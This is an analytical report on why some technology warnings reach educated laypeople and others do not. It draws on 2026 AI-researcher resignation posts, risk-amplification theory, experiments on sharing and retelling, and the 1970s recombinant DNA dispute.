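# Why some warnings about technology spread among educated laypeople and others do not

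## What a technology warning is, and how its spread and its truth are judged

A technology warning is a public claim that a technology will or may cause serious harm unless people act. Scientists, engineers and journalists have issued such warnings about technologies such as gene splicing, computer clocks, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. A few warnings reached millions of people with no training in the technology, but most, including some that turned out to be right, stayed with specialists.

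Two warnings from 2026 show how widely reach can differ. On February 9, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at the AI company Anthropic, posted his resignation letter on the social platform X. "The world is in peril," he wrote, and The American Bazaar reported more than a million views. On September 8, another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned on X and accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Two days later, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reported over 150 million views. Both men were AI insiders who feared that people were acquiring powers faster than they were learning to handle them. The two cases are only loosely comparable, though, because Sharma had written a farewell to colleagues and, in a note he added later in *Why I Left Anthropic*, said he had not expected so many people to share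 it.

### The four parts of a warning

A complete warning has four parts: the hazard, its probability or size, the date by which it may arrive, and the remedy. Coxon's seven posts contain all but the probability. His hazard is superhuman AI systems that acquire real power and could kill everyone, and his date is the end of the decade. For a remedy he looked to agreements between American AI companies to pace their work, and perhaps a temporary ban on improving what models can do. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, gave a probability when he publicly backed Coxon. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that he put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger's period ends in 2036, however, while Coxon's ends around 2030. A reader who saw both statements could easily combine them into "10% by 2030", which neither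 man had claimed.

Sharma's letter is much less specific under this scheme. He named AI, bioweapons and a series of connected crises as hazards, but gave neither a probability nor a date. The closest he came to proposing a remedy was saying that human wisdom must grow as fast as the human capacity to affect the world.

Readers can disagree about whether a warning contains a particular part. Forlini complained that Coxon had failed to tell the public what to do. His posts do mention pacing agreements and a ban, but those are steps for companies and governments. Her complaint is right in the sense that the posts gave private citizens nothing to act on.

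Keeping the parts of a warning separate matters most when someone judges it years later. An author may identify a real hazard, date it thirty years too early and recommend a remedy that would have made it worse, so the question of whether the warning was "right" has no single answer.

### Who the laypeople are, and how to measure what reaches them

Educated laypeople are people who follow news and ideas but have no training in the technology in question. The same person can be an expert on one technology and a layperson on another, as a molecular biologist is on gene splicing and AI. Laypeople learn of warnings from quality newspapers, magazines, books, social media and one another, often through several of these channels. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, on the dangers of pesticides, came out in 1962 as a series in *The New Yorker* and then as a book. Coxon posted on X, gave interviews the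 same day and made headlines at major news organizations. His message then became the first AI warning to reach a group chat that Forlini, who covers AI for *Fortune*, shares with reporters on other subjects. An arts and culture reporter there asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse".

A warning's spread is how many people it reaches. The common measures are views, signatures, news stories and awareness in surveys, and each is poor in a different way.

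A post's view count is only a rough measure of how many people read it, though it looks more exact than the other measures. X's *About view counts* defines the figure as the total number of times logged-in users have viewed a post anywhere on the platform. One person who looks on a computer and then on a phone adds two views, and authors add to their own totals when they view their own posts. X mentions no minimum time, so someone who scrolls past presumably counts as much as someone who reads every word. The count leaves out views of a post embedded in a news article, as well as people who heard about it on television.

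Journalists nonetheless report views as if they were people. Huamani (2026), in *Gambling with our lives*, a story for the Associated Press, wrote that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn't?*, turned the views into 100 million accounts and treated those accounts as a sign of public opinion. No one knows how many separate people saw the posts or how many of them agreed. The comparison with Sharma is more reliable than either total, because both counts come from the same platform and cover roughly the first two days of each post. Repeat viewing may inflate the larger count more, but it would have to be extreme to explain a ratio of about 150 to 1.

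Signatures measure the reach of open letters, short public statements whose force comes largely from who signs them. Signing takes more effort than scrolling, but a signature doesn't always mean that the signer agrees with the whole letter or has read all of it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter asking AI developers for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. It gathered over 50,000 signatures in under two months. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 of the early signatories, heard from 37 and interviewed 21 of those. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Benjamin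 Rosman, who works on robotics, said that a signatory weighs up such a letter and signs if the sentiment is right on average.

A sample of 37 volunteers cannot show what share of 50,000 people held reservations, and Struckman and Kupiec openly acknowledged its bias. But it does show that people can sign a letter while rejecting both the proposed remedy and the reasons for it. A later letter provides similar evidence. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the many signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause.

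Signatures have two more mundane problems. Organizers have to weed out false names. Vice reported that the institute cleaned up its list in 2023 and stopped displaying new signatures while it verified them. The most valuable names may also have been gathered before publication. Struckman and Kupiec describe how the institute, weeks ahead of publication, collected hundreds of signatures by personally approaching researchers and industry figures. Those names reflect the organizers' contacts and help explain later spread, but they are not evidence of it.

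News stories are a useful measure because archives let a researcher count them for 1975 as well as for 2026. But a count gives a front-page investigation the same weight as a reprinted wire report, and a story debunking a warning the same weight as one endorsing it. Coverage also prompts more coverage. On September 10, 2026, *Fortune*'s website ran at least three pieces on Coxon: the Associated Press report, an article asking why his post had spread when others had not, and a commentary faulting its vagueness. A simple count includes all three, although the last two exist partly because the warning was already famous.

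Surveys come closest to measuring how far a warning has spread, since they ask people directly, but their questions are usually too broad to measure the spread of a particular warning. In March 2026, researchers at Caltech (2026) showed 2,187 registered American voters a list of ten technology and AI companies and asked which they had heard of, with no follow-up. Someone can recognize a company's name without knowing what one of its employees warned about. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) contains a question on how much people had heard, read or seen about AI, with answers running from "a great deal" to "nothing at all". The answers rely on people's memories and cover AI as a whole, so they cannot show whether Coxon's warning spread further than Sharma's. Pollsters also have little reason to ask about a warning until it is well known, so there is usually no survey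 on obscure ones.

### Social amplification of risk

Counting tells how far a warning went and nothing about how it got there. The most influential account of the process is Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*. They began with a puzzle: some hazards that experts rate as minor cause public alarm and heavy economic damage. Analysts conventionally calculate risk as

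risk = probability × size of the harm.

If risk is measured by multiplying the probability of an event by the number of deaths it would cause, a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people equals the certain death of one. Most people do not treat the two alike. They also care whether they chose the exposure, whether they can control it, how familiar it is and whether it could kill many people at once. Psychologists use the term "dread risk" for a danger that feels uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and catastrophic.

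Social amplification is the process by which people, media and institutions make a risk signal stronger or weaker as they pass it on. The signal may come from an accident, a scientific report or a resignation. It carries facts (a factory emits so many milligrams of a pollutant a day), an inference (the emissions threaten health), a value judgment (they exceed the permitted level) and symbols, such as the image of "big business". Kasperson and colleagues suspected that adding or removing symbols may be the most powerful way to change a message's strength.

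The message then passes through what they called amplification stations: the scientists who assess the risk, the agencies that manage it, news media, activist groups, opinion leaders, and friends and coworkers. Every station drops part of the message, strengthens or weakens the rest, and sends out a new version. Hubinger acted as a station when he endorsed Coxon and attached a number. At this stage, the volume of information matters regardless of its accuracy, as do open disputes among experts, dramatic presentation, and the associations of particular words.

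People then respond to the risk by using mental shortcuts, fitting it into the politics of their groups, and sometimes attaching a lasting stigma to a place or technology. They also ask what the event might mean for the future, which Kasperson and colleagues called its signal value. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little alarm because everyone understands trains, while a small accident at a nuclear reactor can cause a lot if people take it as a sign that nobody is in control.

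The last stage is secondary effects, such as lost sales, new regulation, lawsuits and damage to neighboring industries. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by over 25%, including cheese from French producers who had at first welcomed their rivals' misfortune. Such effects produce new signals, which restart the cycle. The process can also attenuate a risk, so that a serious and well-documented danger arouses little public interest. Kasperson and colleagues gave indoor radon and smoking as examples.

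Their list of events with potentially high signal value includes officials who resign "in conscience", from which the public infers that managers are hiding something. Many people took Coxon's departure this way. The description fits Sharma's departure equally well, but his letter drew less than a hundredth of the views, so the description does not by itself explain the difference. The framework is best understood as a list of factors to examine. Kasperson and colleagues called it "fledgling" and left open whether it would ever predict anything. Later experiments and media studies bear on that question.

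The James Hutton Institute's *It was like the Titanic* sets out a deeper objection, drawing on criticism that the sociologist Arie Rip made in 1988. Calling a risk amplified implies that it gets more attention than it should, but the framework has no way to measure how much attention a risk should get. A researcher can count how often people wrote "Zika" on Twitter during an outbreak of the virus, but can't say how many mentions would have been too many. Kasperson and colleagues could hardly supply such a standard, since they denied that there is a "true" risk to compare with a socially distorted one. Yet they need something like it, because public alarm about a minor hazard is only puzzling if the experts who call it minor are roughly right.

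### Judging whether a warning was true

The solution is to use the framework only for spread and to judge truth separately, by later evidence about the hazard. A warning is true if later evidence confirmed the hazard, a false alarm if later evidence showed the hazard to be absent or negligible, and unresolved if the evidence so far does neither. These definitions do not depend on how far the warning spread. In the "availability cascade" described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it, and Lichtenberg points out that this can happen to a true claim as readily as to a false one.

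Warnings stated as probabilities are harder to judge. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years at 10% and another puts it at 1%, and an onlooker thinks each equally likely to be right. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, the first person had given that outcome a probability of 0.90 and the second 0.99, so the onlooker's confidence in the first should drop only from 50% to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%. Warnings of human extinction pose another problem, because nobody would survive to record one as true, so a list of resolved extinction warnings can contain only false alarms.

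An even harder case is the prevention problem, which arises when people acted on a warning and no disaster followed. The action may have worked, or there may never have been anything to prevent, and the outcome looks the same either way. Investigators can sometimes tell the two apart by finding a place where people ignored the warning, or by testing the hazard directly.

The prevention problem also means that a warning's spread affects how easily its truth can be judged. A warning that reaches millions is more likely to prompt action. If the harm then doesn't occur, it can be unclear whether the action prevented it or the warning was wrong. Few people act on an obscure warning, so what happens next is a fairer test of it. Famous warnings may therefore look like false alarms more often than they are.

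This is one reason not to study famous warnings alone. Another is that doing so cannot show what made them famous. Suppose 10 of 100 warnings spread widely, and insiders wrote 8 of those 10. From those 10 alone, being an insider seems to help. But if insiders also wrote 72 of the 90 that did not spread widely, their share is 80% in both groups, and being an insider made no difference. Sharma and Coxon both quit the same leading AI company, Sharma seven months earlier, but someone who knew only Coxon's posts might credit his success to the drama of a researcher quitting.

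Adding obscure cases helps, but historians do not find those at random either. They go back to the early warnings about asbestos because asbestos went on to kill people. Nobody has a reason to look up an equally obscure warning about something harmless, so the neglected warnings that historians find are probably more accurate than neglected warnings in general.

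## What experiments and media studies say about which warnings get passed on

Experiments avoid the bias in historians' choice of cases, because researchers decide in advance what people will see and then record what they do with it. A researcher can give the same balanced facts to a dozen groups, or show readers different headlines for one story, and compare the results. The material, which includes headlines, newspaper articles, facts about a chemical and pop songs, is mostly simpler than a full technology warning. Some studies count how often people open a story, others count how often they send it to someone else, and others track how it changes when people retell it. A feature of a story that helps with one of these can hinder another.

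### Which hazards draw a large response

In 1992 Ortwin Renn, one of the originators of the social amplification framework, and his colleagues studied 128 hazard events in the United States, comparing the physical harm, press coverage, laypeople's perceptions and wider social and economic effects of each. The number of people exposed to a hazard affected perceptions and wider effects more than the number of injuries and deaths did. Renn and his colleagues judged this social response to be fairly rational. Exposure gives some idea of the harm a future event could do, which a count of past injuries and deaths can miss. If a chemical leak reaches 50,000 people and injures nobody, the neighbors still have good reason to worry about another leak.

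Comparing past events cannot easily show whether coverage worries people or whether editors cover what people already worry about. *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation* (2026) tested the first possibility in an experiment on generative AI as a source of health advice. Participants who got coverage that played up the risks perceived more risk than those who got coverage that played up the benefits. The difference in coverage accounted for about 20% of the variation in perceived risk that remained after setting aside the other factors in the experiment. Describing the AI as a professional model lowered perceived risk, but that effect was much smaller, at about 5%. The experiment shows that coverage can change how dangerous a technology seems, but not that the more worried participants told anyone else.

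### What happens when people retell a warning

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) ran a laboratory version of the game of telephone with 15 chains of about ten people each. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about triclosan, a widely used antibacterial agent whose safety is disputed, and then discussed it with a second person for as long as they liked. The second person talked to a third, and so on. Only one participant claimed to know anything about triclosan beforehand, and that person failed basic questions on it.

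Most of the facts soon disappeared. In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information, of which 13 reached the next conversation and 3 reached the end, all distorted. People along the chain added seven new pieces, two of which also reached the end. The chains also became less alike. On average, 53% of the information in one chain was missing from another at the first step, and 87% at the tenth. One chain came to focus on Greenpeace protests and another on breastfeeding.

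The sense of danger lasted better. Two coders marked each sentence as negative, positive or neutral about triclosan. Both negative and positive sentences became rarer down the chain, but the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their data imply that about 24% of the negative ones remained by the tenth person and only about 11% of the positive ones. A message that began evenly balanced would then have become

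0.24 / (0.24 + 0.11) ≈ 69% negative,

even though it contained far fewer alarming sentences than at the start. Nobody has to exaggerate for a message to become more alarming. It is enough that people drop the reassuring parts sooner.

People also shifted the message toward their own opinion. Those who thought triclosan more dangerous tended to drop positive statements and add negative ones, and those who thought it less dangerous tended to do the reverse. Moussaïd and colleagues estimated that a listener moved about 45% of the way from their earlier opinion to the tone of the message. On a scale from 0 (no danger) to 1 (extreme danger), someone who started at 0.4 and heard a message at 0.8 would end up at 0.4 + 0.45 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.58, and would then shift the message toward that opinion. In computer simulations, repeating this many times drove messages to extremes and could even reverse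 them, making an alarming message reassuring in a group of relaxed people or the opposite in a group of worried people.

The participants were already worried, with an average initial concern of about 0.65. Moussaïd and colleagues estimated this from questions about chemicals in food and cosmetics because none of the participants knew about triclosan. The experiment therefore shows what happens to news about a chemical among people who already distrust chemicals, and is weaker evidence that alarm outlasts reassurance in general.

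In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) asked whether dread risks are especially prone to this effect. Earlier surveys by the psychologist Paul Slovic and others had found that people want stricter regulation of high-dread hazards than of low-dread ones with the same death toll. Jagiello and Hills used nuclear energy as the high-dread topic and food additives as the low-dread one, and ran seven chains of eight positions on each. Participants wrote messages instead of talking. The first person in every chain read four documents containing a total of 21 positive and 21 negative statements. To measure dread, the researchers asked how concerned people would be about a new nuclear plant near their home, or about an increase in food additives in their country. On a scale from 0 to 1, average concern was 0.48 for the nuclear plant and 0.36 for food additives.

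Of the statements that were either positive or negative, 74% were negative in the nuclear chains and 65% in the food-additive chains. Jagiello and Hills also concluded that negativity grew faster for the dreaded topic, but their evidence is weak. The increase along the chain was statistically significant for nuclear energy but not for food additives, yet a direct comparison found no significant difference between the two. Participants' own sense of risk rose about equally for both topics. Nuclear energy also differs from food additives in many ways besides dread, and the question about a plant near home may have made nuclear energy seem closer. Dread probably makes retellings somewhat more negative, but this experiment doesn't show by how much.

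Jagiello and Hills also tested the effect of bringing back the balanced facts. At the sixth of eight positions, each of the 14 chains split into two branches, for a total of 154 people. In one branch the sixth person read only the fifth person's message, while in the other the sixth person also read the four original documents. The rate of distortion was 20% with the documents and 61% without them. The documents also gave people more to write about. But in the nuclear chains, the better-informed messages were still more negative than those at the start, and not significantly less negative than those in the other branch. Jagiello and Hills suggest that people searched the documents for whatever confirmed the message they had just read. With only seven people in each group, a moderate calming effect could easily have gone unnoticed. The result is still discouraging for anyone who hopes to calm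 an alarmed public by republishing the facts.

Participants who already knew more about their topic were less affected by negative messages. The correlation between the negativity of the message they received and the rise in their own sense of risk was 0.54 among the third who knew least and 0.34 among the third who knew most. Most participants were in their early twenties and came from around two universities, so they were roughly the educated laypeople this report is about. Their general education did not stop them from absorbing the tone of what they read. Amplification also does not seem to require a frightened audience, since acute stress reduced it in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* (2020).

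Participants in both sets of chains had to pass something on, but people outside the laboratory can keep quiet or tell others that everything is fine. *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments* (2020) describes a game in which members of a network could send "safe" or "danger" signals to their neighbors before a disaster that might or might not strike. Safe signals spread significantly faster, so false reassurances spread faster than true warnings. In a later version with repeated rounds, *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* (2022), false reassurances spread further than true warnings in the first round, but true warnings spread further in later rounds. Warning people about a new technology is usually like the first round, because they have never experienced the disaster being described.

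### What readers click on and what they send to others

Berger and Milkman's *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (2011) is the study most relevant to educated laypeople. They recorded all 6,956 articles that appeared on the *New York Times* home page between August 30 and November 30, 2008, and checked every 15 minutes which ones were on the newspaper's most-emailed list. About 20% made the list. A computer program measured how positive each article was by counting its positive and negative words, and human raters judged how much anger, anxiety, awe or sadness a random sample of 2,566 articles evoked. The analysis accounted for where on the home page each article appeared and for how long.

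Anger had the largest effect. An article that evoked one standard deviation more anger than average was 34% more likely to make the list, so a 20% chance would become about 27%. Awe and practical usefulness each raised the chance by 30%, interest by 25% and anxiety by 21%, while sadness reduced it by 16%. Berger and Milkman attribute the pattern to arousal. Anger, anxiety and awe, they argue, stir people to act, which includes sharing articles, while sadness makes people passive. They tested this in three experiments with 45 to 49 participants each. In one, people read about an airline that had damaged a band's guitars. When its staff seemed not to care and it refused to pay, readers rated their willingness to share the story at 5.7 out of 7. When it offered to help with the cost, they rated it at 3.4. In another experiment, making an injury story sadder reduced willingness to share from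 3.8 to 2.4.

In these experiments, people said what they would do, which is weaker evidence than what they did. The newspaper data are limited too, because they cover a period that included a stock market crash and a presidential election. The articles that scored highest on anxiety were about falling share and house prices, which threatened many readers directly. Emotion also explained only a small part of what made the list. The emotional variables reached 0.07 on a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1, and adding usefulness, interest, surprise, placement, length, author and timing raised this to 0.28. Articles were more likely to make the list if they had more famous authors or spent longer in prominent positions. An extra 2.9 hours as the lead story went with the same increase in an article's chance of making the list as the extra anger did.

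Berger and Milkman found that positive articles were more likely than negative ones to make the *New York Times* most-emailed list, contrary to the common belief that bad news spreads more. Watson, van der Linden and colleagues found the opposite on social media in *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024). They examined 95,282 articles published between 2019 and 2021 by the *New York Times*, *The Guardian*, the *Daily Mail* and the *New York Post*. Users posted links to negative articles 1.91 times as often as links to other articles, after adjusting for article characteristics. The effect was much larger on Facebook (98% more posts) than on Twitter (34% more), and it was stronger for articles about politicians on the opposite side from the newspaper. It also held for the *New York Times* alone, so a difference between newspapers cannot explain the conflict with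 Berger and Milkman.

The two studies' findings might differ because people share differently by email and on Facebook. People who email an article usually have a particular friend or relative in mind and may not want to spoil that person's day, whereas a Facebook post goes to a crowd, and the platform's algorithm helps decide who sees it. Readers' habits may also have changed between 2008 and 2019, and the two teams measured tone in different ways. Watson and colleagues list earlier studies with results in both directions, including one on Dutch articles in which positive tone predicted sharing better than negative tone did. The evidence suggests that negative news spreads more on present-day social media, but it doesn't show that bad news travels further in general.

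Neither of these large data sets came from a randomized experiment, but there is experimental data on clicks. The website Upworthy routinely showed different headlines for the same story to randomly chosen visitors. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analyzed 12,448 of these tests, with 53,699 headlines and more than 205 million views. They had registered their hypotheses before they saw the data. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the share of viewers who clicked by 2.3% in relative terms, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. About 139 of every 10,000 viewers clicked on an average headline, so one more negative word would bring in roughly three more.

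The individual emotions did not behave as Robertson and colleagues had expected. They had predicted that words of anger, fear and sadness would all raise clicks. Only sadness did. The effects run almost exactly opposite to those for the most-emailed list:

| One standard deviation more | Change in chance of making the most-emailed list (Berger and Milkman) | Change in odds of a click (Robertson and colleagues) |
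|---|---|---|
| Anger | +34% | no clear effect |
| Anxiety or fear | +21% | −0.7% |
| Sadness | −16% | +0.7% |
| Positive tone | +13% | −0.8% |

Robertson and colleagues suggest that people open stories out of curiosity but share them to show something about themselves, because reading is private and sharing is public. That is plausible, but the two teams also measured emotion differently. One counted emotional words in a short headline, and the other had people judge how a whole article would make readers feel. Counting words from a list can miss frightening headlines and pick up ones that frighten nobody. The effect sizes are not comparable either, because changing a few words alters a story far less than replacing it with another.

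Matias (2024), who had helped to publish the Upworthy archive, later reported that 22% of its tests had probably not assigned headlines properly at random. The *Correction to the Upworthy Research Archive* puts the number at 7,004 tests, all from between June 2013 and January 2014. The likely cause was a server cache that showed everyone the same headline for a while, then switched to the next. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without the suspect tests and got nearly identical results. *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, which had compared 24,333 pairs of headlines from the same archive, also got nearly identical results when its analysis was repeated without those tests. According to Matias, it too found that negative emotion words raised clicks. Headlines with "I", "she" or "they" also did better, and those with "we" did worse.

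This second finding may apply to technology warnings, many of which are written on behalf of humanity as a whole. But Upworthy's readers were choosing among light stories in 2013 to 2015, and a pronoun may not have the same effect in a scientist's open letter.

### How much depends on early chance

Most of the effects so far are modest. The largest, for negative articles on Facebook, roughly doubles sharing, while Coxon's posts got about 150 times as many views as Sharma's letter. Small differences in how willing people are to share can still produce large differences in spread, because sharing compounds. Suppose 1,000 people see a post at first and each reader brings in R new readers on average, with R below 1. The total number of readers is then

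1,000 + 1,000R + 1,000R² + … = 1,000 / (1 − R).

A feature that makes people slightly more likely to share a post can add far more readers if the post is already close to spreading widely. Suppose a post starts with 1,000 readers and each reader brings in an average of R more. If R is 0.50, the post reaches 2,000 people in total, and a 10% increase in sharing raises that to about 2,200. If R is 0.90, the same 10% increase raises the total from 10,000 to 100,000.

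Compounding magnifies accidents in the same way. Salganik, Dodds and Watts observed this in an experiment they reported in 2006 in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. On their website, 14,341 participants could listen to unknown songs and download them. Some participants chose without any information about others. The researchers divided the rest among eight separate copies of the market, where participants could see how often earlier arrivals had downloaded each song. Every copy began with the same songs and no downloads, so any difference between them had to come from who arrived first and what they happened to like.

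Seeing other people's choices made the popular songs more popular and the unpopular ones less so. It also made success harder to predict, because different songs did best in different copies. When Salganik and colleagues made the download counts more prominent, both effects grew. The best songs still rarely did poorly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could finish almost anywhere. A repeat of the experiment with a very different group of participants gave similar results.

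In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts later tested whether falsely presenting a song as popular would make it popular. They used a similar market with 12,207 participants and inverted the ranking, so that the least downloaded songs appeared to be the most downloaded. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the market as a whole did not settle into the false ranking, partly because the very best songs regained their popularity.

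"Quality" in these experiments means appeal, which Salganik and colleagues measured by what people downloaded when they could not see anyone else's choices. Unlike a song, a warning can be true or false regardless of its appeal, so the experiments don't show that the most accurate warnings will rarely do poorly. News also differs from a website full of unknown songs because editors choose what to put on the front page and well-known authors start with large audiences. Those advantages make getting the first few thousand readers less a matter of luck, but it still depends on events such as what else is in the news that day.

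### What the results predict for a technology warning

A warning that makes people angry at someone should spread further than one that leaves them sad about the state of the world. Having a company or an official to blame helps, as in the story of the guitars. A warning should also spread better by email if it tells readers something they can use, but this may not hold for other channels. Berger and Milkman found that useful articles were, if anything, less likely to be picked up by blogs. A frightening headline doesn't guarantee readers, and the qualities that get people to open a warning may differ from those that get them to pass it on.

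A warning is likely to lose some of its qualifications as people retell it. If an expert says that a technology has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and explains why it will probably turn out fine, the explanation is likely to drop out sooner than the disaster, at least among people who are already uneasy. The chain experiments do not support a more precise prediction about which facts survive, since Moussaïd and colleagues found no significant difference in how quickly several types of information disappeared. A later correction would probably fix some of the facts but leave much of the unease.

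The same warning should grow more alarming in one community and fade in another, depending on what people there already believed. Reassurance should weaken a first warning about an unfamiliar hazard more than a similar warning made after an accident or a near miss. Timing is therefore part of the explanation, and an argument that fails when one author makes it can succeed when another makes it a few years later.

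Spread should also be easier to predict for groups of warnings than for any single one. If angry warnings by well-known people spread more on average, the difference will show in a comparison of a hundred warnings but may not in a comparison of two. Nobody can check how a famous warning would have done with different first readers, so an explanation of why it spread can fit every known fact and still mistake luck for a cause.

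## Recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1977: scientists warn about their own research

The dispute over recombinant DNA comes close to a test of one warning on different audiences. Between 1973 and 1976, scientists warned of much the same hazard four times, first in a letter to a journal and last in front of television cameras in a packed city hall. The four occasions are not independent, since each prepared the way for the next, but the hazard changed too little to explain why the audience grew so much.

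### Gene splicing and the feared accident

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different organisms. In The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Genetic Engineering*, a 1977 public television program, Jim Lehrer explained the technique by cutting a piece from one of two wires representing DNA from two species and splicing it into the other. Laboratories cut DNA at particular points with proteins called restriction enzymes. One of them, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces it has cut can join. A researcher can use it to insert a gene into a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium. Researchers usually use the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, or *E. coli*, because it is easy to grow. One cell can become 100 billion in a day, each carrying the new gene.

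*E. coli* also lives in the human gut. People feared that a bacterium carrying a harmful gene, such as one for a toxin, for antibiotic resistance or from a tumor virus, would leave the laboratory on someone's hands or down a drain, settle in human intestines and spread. To cause harm this way, the bacterium had to escape, survive outside, colonize a gut (or pass its plasmid to a bacterium that could) and do harm there. Nobody in 1973 had good estimates of the probabilities of these four steps. Because the probabilities multiply, if one expert's estimate for every step was ten times another's, their estimates of the chance of an accident would differ 10,000-fold.

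The worry began with an experiment planned by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and his student Janet Mertz. They intended to combine bacterial DNA with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, and put the hybrid into *E. coli* (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). In June 1971 Robert Pollack, who had taught Mertz on a summer course, called Berg to object. Berg was indignant, but after consulting colleagues he shelved that part of the work, and the public heard nothing about it.

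### Two letters, 1973 and 1974

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a research conference in New Hampshire that he and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics and put the result into *E. coli*. Two younger scientists asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for time to discuss the hazards, and the chairs set aside about half an hour on the last morning. Those present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a committee and to publish their request, which appeared in *Science* that September. Singer and Söll wrote that researchers might eventually create hybrid plasmids or viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature", and that some might endanger laboratory workers and the public. They did not estimate how likely these harms were or when they might occur, and they asked only for a committee.

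Hardly anyone outside biology noticed the scientists' warning. Peterson's *Biotechnology in the Public Eye, 1973-1994* (1996) found no stories on the subject in *Time*, *Newsweek* or *U.S. News & World Report* before 1974. In the Science History Institute's *Science, Interrupted* (2025), Victor McElheny recalls that even he, a science reporter for the *New York Times*, learned of the technique and the worry about it by accident in April 1974, when he telephoned some scientists about another story.

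By then Berg was leading the academy's committee. Researchers were calling daily to ask for the plasmid, and he found that some had not thought about the dangers of their proposed experiments. Mertz had also made the technique much easier by cutting the number of enzymes it needed from six to two, and she later said that a bright high school student could have done it. At the committee's meeting that month, Berg recalled, Norton Zinder said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments.

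Eleven scientists signed a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment: those that gave bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and those that linked DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA. The group announced the letter at a Washington press conference on July 18, 1974, and published it in three journals. In May, McElheny had written about benefits for farmers and doctors. The headline on his new story was "Genetic Tests Renounced Over Possible Hazards", and the *San Francisco Chronicle*'s was "A Danger in Manmade Bacteria".

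The new letter described the hazard in more detail than the old one, but the bigger difference was the remedy it proposed. The old letter asked for a committee, which gave newspapers little to report. In the new one, leading scientists gave up their own experiments and asked everyone else to do the same, an unusual event that newspapers could report on the day it happened. The scientists had also called in reporters. According to Peterson, laboratories everywhere seem to have complied.

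### Asilomar, 1975, and the subjects it left out

Some 150 scientists from the United States and a dozen other countries met at the Asilomar conference center in California from February 24 to 27, 1975, to decide how the work might resume. Sixteen reporters attended after agreeing to file no stories until the meeting ended. On the third evening a panel of lawyers told the scientists that they and their universities could face ruinous lawsuits, and the organizers then worked through the night on a statement. The statement matched the strictness of laboratory precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment and called for "biological containment", meaning crippled strains of *E. coli* that would die if they escaped. Only four or five people voted against it. One was James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the 1974 letter and now regretted it.

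Reporters' accounts were mostly respectful. A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, adopted the statement as interim rules the next day. Peterson found two newsmagazine stories in all of 1975. The conference, which historians of science still discuss, therefore made a fairly small impression on ordinary readers at the time.

Critics complained that the meeting's organizers had reduced a large question to one of laboratory safety. David Baltimore, who opened the meeting, announced that it would not cover medical uses, commercial uses or biological weapons, according to Matthew Cobb, a zoologist who has written a history of the period. Science for the People, an activist group with several molecular biologists among its members, sent an open letter arguing that biologists could not regulate the technique wisely on their own. The group wanted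 the halt to continue until the public had a say. Participants received the letter on the third day but never formally discussed it. Few of them knew that Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method. Berg had found out a few weeks earlier and was furious. Cobb thinks the meeting would have collapsed if a reporter had learned of the application.

Decades later, Berg answered the complaint by saying that the agenda was deliberately narrow, partly because time was short and partly because the other applications were speculative and distant, whereas a risk to public health was urgent. This is a fair defense for leaving out genetic changes to human beings, which were a long way off, but a weaker one for leaving out commerce, since the patent application already existed. It also doesn't settle who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers,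 told the participants that this was an ethical judgment, which their expertise did not qualify them to make alone.

### Cambridge, 1976

The NIH turned the Asilomar statement into detailed rules with four levels of laboratory, from P1, with only standard precautions, to P4, which was completely sealed. Harvard planned a P3 laboratory, with air locks and restricted access, in the middle of Cambridge, Massachusetts. Barbara Ackerman, a city councillor, heard about it at a Harvard meeting. The night before, she had watched *The Andromeda Strain*, a film in which a germ from space escapes containment in a supposedly secure laboratory. The Science History Institute's *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025) describes how she took her worries to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci. On June 8 the *Boston Phoenix*, an alternative newspaper, put "BIOHAZARDS AT HARVARD" on its cover.

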